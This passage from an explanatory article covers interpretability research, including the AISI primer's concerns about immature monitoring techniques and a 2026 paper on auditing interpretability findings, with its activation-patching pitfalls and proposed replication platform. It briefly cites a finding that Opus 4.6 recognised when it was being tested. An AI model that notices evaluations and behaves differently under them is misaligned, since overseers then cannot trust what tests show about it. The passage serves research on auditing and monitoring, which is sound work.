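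Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that many monitoring techniques are new, that researchers have little understanding of how well they work, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

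### Auditing the interpretability studies

If a company bases a safety decision on an interpretability finding, someone outside the research team may need to check the finding. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) argues that the field has no standard way to do this. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their experimental methods made the results impossible to compare.

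Small choices in activation patching can change the result. Researchers run a model on a normal prompt and on an altered one, then copy a single activation from the normal run into the altered run and measure how far this restores the original output. A large effect suggests that the component that produced the activation matters for the behaviour. But using a different altered prompt, or measuring probabilities instead of raw scores, can change which components seem most important. A group of components with large effects may also include some that the behaviour doesn't need, so researchers should check what happens when they remove each one.

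Lan and colleagues list several other common failings, with a check for each. Researchers may show only favourable examples, and a random sample would reveal this. They may not have tried their method on a random network or on scrambled labels, where it ought to fail. The NLA with an implausible starting point is a similar test, because it shows how much of a description's plausibility comes from the way training began.

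One proposal is an online platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms of a study at any time, including results too small for a paper of their own. Experts would turn recurring lessons into guidelines. A second proposed system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. For the claim that Opus 4.6 recognised tests, the record could include the NLA's descriptions, the comparison with real conversations and the assumption that the verbaliser did not introduce the suspicion of being tested. If a later experiment disproved that assumption, readers could see which conclusions to reconsider.

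The guidelines would set minimum requirements, and a study that met them could still be wrong. Lan and colleagues also warn against trusting the system before researchers have tested and refined it in practice. They ask the field to help build the platform because the system would depend on people continuing to check one another's work.
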